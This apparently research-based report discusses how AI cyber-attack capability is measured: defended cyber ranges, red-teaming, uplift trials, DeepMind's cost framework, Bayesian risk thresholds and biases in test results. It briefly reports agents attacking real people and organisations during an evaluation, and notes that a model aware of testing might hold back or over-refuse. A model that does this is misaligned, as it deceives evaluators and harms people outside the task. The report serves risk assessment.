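Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine skills over many steps and recover from its mistakes. They are more relevant than single-task tests to ransomware, espionage and attacks on infrastructure, which all require moving through a network. They matter less for worms, which spread by repeating one break-in.

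The main weakness of these ranges is that they have no active defenders. AISI said this was partly why it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Its later Zero Energy range also had no security team.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published one of the few tests in which a defender responds to the attacker. They first let an AI agent attack several simulated networks that nobody was defending. Then they repeated the attacks with a second AI agent that could strengthen the machines, watch for intruders and react to them. The table shows the results for the most effective defences.

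| Network | Attacker's success with no defender | Attacker's success with an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Small test network, 6 machines | 100% of flags | None |
| Larger test network, 30 machines | 100% of flags | None |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines | None |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines | 45% fewer machines, and progress three times slower |

These results show how much a score on an undefended range can exaggerate the danger to a defended one. They probably also exaggerate what defenders can do. In one set-up, the defending agent had full control of every machine. A real company could not let an agent reconfigure everything at once without disrupting its staff. On the test networks, a defender based on Opus 4.6 finished its first round of security changes within 4 to 15 minutes of an hour-long exercise, so some of the improvement may come from quickly removing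 weaknesses the designers had planted rather than from catching an intruder. Some of the researchers also work for the company that supplied the military exercise.

A test that measures only the time to detection can be misleading about how well an AI defender protects a network. On the company network, a smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model did. But it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

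Defended ranges measure an attacker's ability relative to the defender's. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see it as an advantage that the defender improves along with the attacker, which keeps the test difficult. However, the attacker's score could stay flat for years while both sides became far more capable and companies without AI defenders faced growing danger. Evaluators could detect this by also testing each new attacker against an old, unchanged defender.

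AISI has also run several frontier models against a staging copy of its own systems that had the same detection and defences as the live version. Every model found flaws worth fixing. This kind of test is more realistic than a purpose-built range, but each test covers only one organisation.

More realistic tests can themselves be dangerous. Agents attacked real people and organisations during an AISI evaluation that compared an existing range with a new one, testing seven models over 122 runs.

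### Tests and evidence that involve people

In an expert-led assessment, often called red-teaming, security specialists probe a model in whatever way seems promising. This comes closest to showing what an advanced actor could get from a model, because a state team also has experts, tools and time. It can reveal abilities that nobody thought to write a test for. But another team may get a different result, and it can be hard to tell how much of a success was due to the experts rather than the model. A short assessment by a few people also tends to underestimate what a state could do in a year.

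Uplift trials are the most direct test of whether AI helps people who lack skill, but they are slow. RAND's trial ended in January 2026, and by April an agent could solve every challenge in it without human help. The strongest attackers are also unlikely to volunteer, so trials mainly measure uplift for less capable attackers (OC1 and OC2).

Which risk a test tracks depends heavily on whether the model's safeguards are on. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing before the developer adds any safeguards, after it adds them, and as close to release as possible. A test without safeguards is the better guide to what a state could do with a stolen model. Casual misuse is better judged with safeguards on, since that is the version most casual users can get. Testing without them overstates the risk of casual misuse, unless a comparable open-weight model is already available.

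Monitoring of real misuse, such as Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, covers actual attackers and sometimes their victims. It can show that a test has missed something important, but it gives little warning of a new kind of catastrophe, since the first case may be the catastrophe. It also reveals least about state attackers.

### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed a four-step framework for connecting these kinds of evidence. It starts from what attacks cost, on the theory that AI is most dangerous where it makes an expensive stage of an attack cheap.

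1. **Collect attacks.** Google's threat analysts had catalogued more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The researchers combined these with records of other incidents and chose a set of typical attacks, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They compare this set to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation, and they intend to update it as attacks change.
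2. **Find the costly stages.** For each attack, they ask which stages take the most time, labour and expert knowledge, and which are hardest to repeat against many targets.
3. **Design tests for those stages.** Each test should show whether AI makes the stage faster, more reliable, easier for an unskilled person or easier to repeat.
4. **Add up the savings.** A weighted average gives the model a "cost differential score", with more weight for common or critical attacks.

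Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work: 10 on reconnaissance, 60 on writing an exploit and 30 on moving through the network. A model cuts reconnaissance to 5 hours and exploit writing to 6, but doesn't shorten the third stage. The attack now takes 41 hours, almost three-quarters of them spent moving through the network. A model that wrote exploits instantly would save only 6 more hours, so the most informative test is now how much a model speeds up movement through the network.

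The first version of the framework did not meet all its aims. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 50 new challenges with outside organisations and tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model, on them. It solved 12, including 6 of the 8 easy ones and none of the 12 hard ones. The challenges were capture-the-flag tasks, and the results are success rates. They don't show how many hours the model would have saved a person, because measuring that requires a comparison with people working without it.

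The scores for different stages are also hard to compare. Gemini solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers attributed this partly to the detection challenges usually needing shorter sequences of commands. In Irregular's tests eighteen months later, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but only about half the time at evasion. The models and the tasks both differed, so neither result shows which stage AI helps most. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues thought other tests neglected evasion, and it remains a serious gap in testing for anyone worried about state attackers.

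One criterion for choosing the attacks was how often they occur, which is sensible for a company deciding what to defend against. But catastrophic attacks are likely to be rare, so an average weighted by frequency could stay low even if one very dangerous attack became much cheaper to carry out. Reporting each type of attack separately would be better for assessing catastrophic risk.

### From test results to a probability

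Someone still has to decide whether the results are bad enough to act on. Most company thresholds are yes-or-no questions with vague terms such as "meaningful" help. A few have used numbers. Magic's policy refers to a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs, and OpenAI's 2023 draft suggested that a model could be high-risk if it cut the time an operator spends on key tasks by more than half. OpenAI later dropped that figure for reasons that are not publicly known.

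*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that the risk has crossed a threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, each with several possible states and a probability for each state. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second, and a table gives the size of the effect. When new evidence changes one node, a program recalculates all the others.

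Their own illustration is about phishing. It links the quality of AI-written messages and the strength of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. It has no worked numbers, so here is a small example for worms with invented ones:

- Before testing, there is a 10% chance that a model can help a lone hacker write an exploit good enough for a worm.
- A model with this ability passes a certain test 80% of the time. A model without it passes 20% of the time.
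- There is a 70% chance that most owners patch slowly.
- If the model has the ability, the chance that the risk is intolerable is 50% with slow patching and 10% with fast patching. If the model lacks the ability, the chance is 1%.

With these figures, the chance of an intolerable risk before the test is about 5%. If the model passes,

chance that it has the ability = (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

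chance that the risk is intolerable = 0.31 × (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1) + 0.69 × 0.01 ≈ 12%

If the model fails the test, the chance of an intolerable risk drops to about 2%. The network can also estimate the effects of policy. If the model passed but everyone patched quickly, the chance would be about 4%, so in this example fast patching would lower the estimate by more than the pass raised it.

Choosing the inputs is harder than doing the arithmetic, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method yet exists for turning test results into probabilities. They suggest combining data with experts' estimates and giving more weight to experts who are more confident, though confident experts can be wrong. They also want researchers to check a network against events, for example by asking whether it would have predicted the GTG-1002 campaign from information available beforehand. Society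 would still have to decide how much risk is intolerable.

A network can also overstate the chance that a model has an ability if similar tests are treated as independent. In the example, passing a second, independent test would raise that chance from 31% to 64%. But if the second test is mostly a copy of the first, the chance should stay close to 31%. Many cyber tests use the same kinds of task, so several high scores may provide little more evidence than one.

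### What can make a result misleading

**Saturation** hides progress because a much better model gets about the same score. When AISI tested models without its token limit, it could no longer calculate time horizons. In the Bayesian example, if models pass a saturated test 80% of the time whether or not they have the dangerous ability, a pass doesn't change the estimate.

**Contamination** makes a model look more capable than it is because the model has already seen the answers. This usually happens in training, but an agent with internet access can also look up a solution during the test. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues observed their agents retrieving published write-ups. If contamination raised the pass rate of models without the ability from 20% to 50%, a pass in the example would imply a 7% chance of intolerable risk instead of 12%. Rodriguez and colleagues avoided published challenges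 for this reason. But outsiders can't check whether secret tests are fair or realistic. Tests based on recently discovered flaws in real software are a good compromise, but they go out of date quickly.

**Token budgets** usually make a model look weaker than it is. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their progress through the cyber ranges rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens they used, so going from 10 million to 100 million tokens helped about as much as going from 1 million to 10 million. AISI did not observe a point where the gains stopped.

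Attackers can easily afford larger budgets. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a cyber range attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. By contrast, Rodriguez and colleagues allowed Gemini only 30 commands per challenge. AISI also uses simple software around the model, which lowers success rates, and an attacker with months to prepare would build something better.

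**Cyber ranges without defenders** make attacks on well-run organisations look easier than they are. Such a range may be realistic for a small company with no security staff. The error is therefore largest for the targets that matter most in a national catastrophe, such as power companies with good monitoring.

**Awareness of being tested** can bias a result in either direction. A model that recognises a test might hold back and look less capable, or refuse more requests than usual and make its safeguards look stronger. It might also treat the test as a game and attack targets that it would leave alone on a real network. Awareness might help explain why Astra behaved well in OpenAI's test of tempting targets but not in AISI's simulations, though the scores alone aren't enough to tell. Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use would help to detect this bias.

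Results also go out of date, sometimes without a new model release, as they did with Mythos Preview. These biases don't reliably cancel out. A test with a small budget and no defenders could overstate the risk to a weakly defended hospital and understate it for a power company, or the reverse.

### Can a benchmark score stand for risk?

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a model of nine attacks to convert AI benchmark scores into expected damage. In an online discussion of this approach, one critic doubted that breaking the risk into parts was better than describing the AI model to experts and asking them to estimate the yearly damage. He also thought Mythos Preview's benchmark scores were weak evidence of its likely impact.

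His main objection was that the calculation leaves out how people react. If attacks become very profitable, many more criminals will attempt them. If losses rise sharply, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. An expert estimating total damage can allow for these reactions, but a formula that multiplies separate estimates omits them unless somebody builds them in.

The modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited older research in which splitting a question into parts produced better estimates. When experts give only a total, they may be picturing different scenarios without realising it. Separate estimates also show where the risk comes from, which helps a company decide which safeguards to add. The critic answered that if experts agree on every part but disagree on the total, the modellers have only hidden the disagreement by choosing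 a formula.

The modellers accepted much of the criticism. They said the method's main limitation was probably that it used only two benchmarks, and that some experts had found the benchmark tasks irrelevant to the attack stage they were judging. They plan to add cyber ranges, incident records and closer study of what models do during tests. They also agreed that the model's biggest drawback was probably that it was fixed, but they weren't confident that asking for a total would account for reactions any better.

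Their results do show that the choice of benchmark matters. For ransomware against small companies, the one attack that human experts estimated in full, the expected damage depended much more on the BountyBench score than on the Cybench score. BountyBench is generally harder and more realistic, which probably made it more informative to the experts. The estimate cost about $10,000, which is little compared with the cost of developing a frontier model, but it took eight weeks, which is slow given the pace of new releases.

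GovAI's worm survey offers some evidence on the dispute because its respondents estimated the chance of a worm both directly and in parts. Multiplying the median estimates for the parts gave a much higher chance than the direct estimates did. The two questions were not identical, and multiplying medians is crude, but the gap is large enough that relying on either method alone looks unsafe. The modellers hope to check the detailed estimates against direct ones, which seems the best approach for now.

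A benchmark score can't measure risk on its own. It can be good evidence about one obstacle to an attack, provided that the obstacle limits the attack and the test is still hard enough to separate models.

### Matching tests to threats

Each of the main threats needs a different indicator. A model could score very well on tests of exploit development and still be little help in a long operation against a power company, and a novice might be unable to use either ability if the safeguards work.

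| Threat | Best indicator | What exists publicly | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass worms | Reliable exploits against widely used software that need no action by the victim | Partial. Irregular publishes FrontierCyber results on real products, and ExploitGym tests known vulnerabilities | Results for each feature a worm needs, and success rates across many ordinary machines |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Long, stealthy operations against defended networks that include operational technology | Only separate pieces. AISI has an industrial range without defenders, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested other networks with AI defenders | A published test that combines industrial equipment, active defenders and weeks of hidden access |
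| Casual misuse | Trials with novices who use the released model with its safeguards on | Yes, but out of date. RAND's trial used models from 2025, which sometimes refused requests | A trial with late-2026 models and agents, including novices who try to get around the safeguards |
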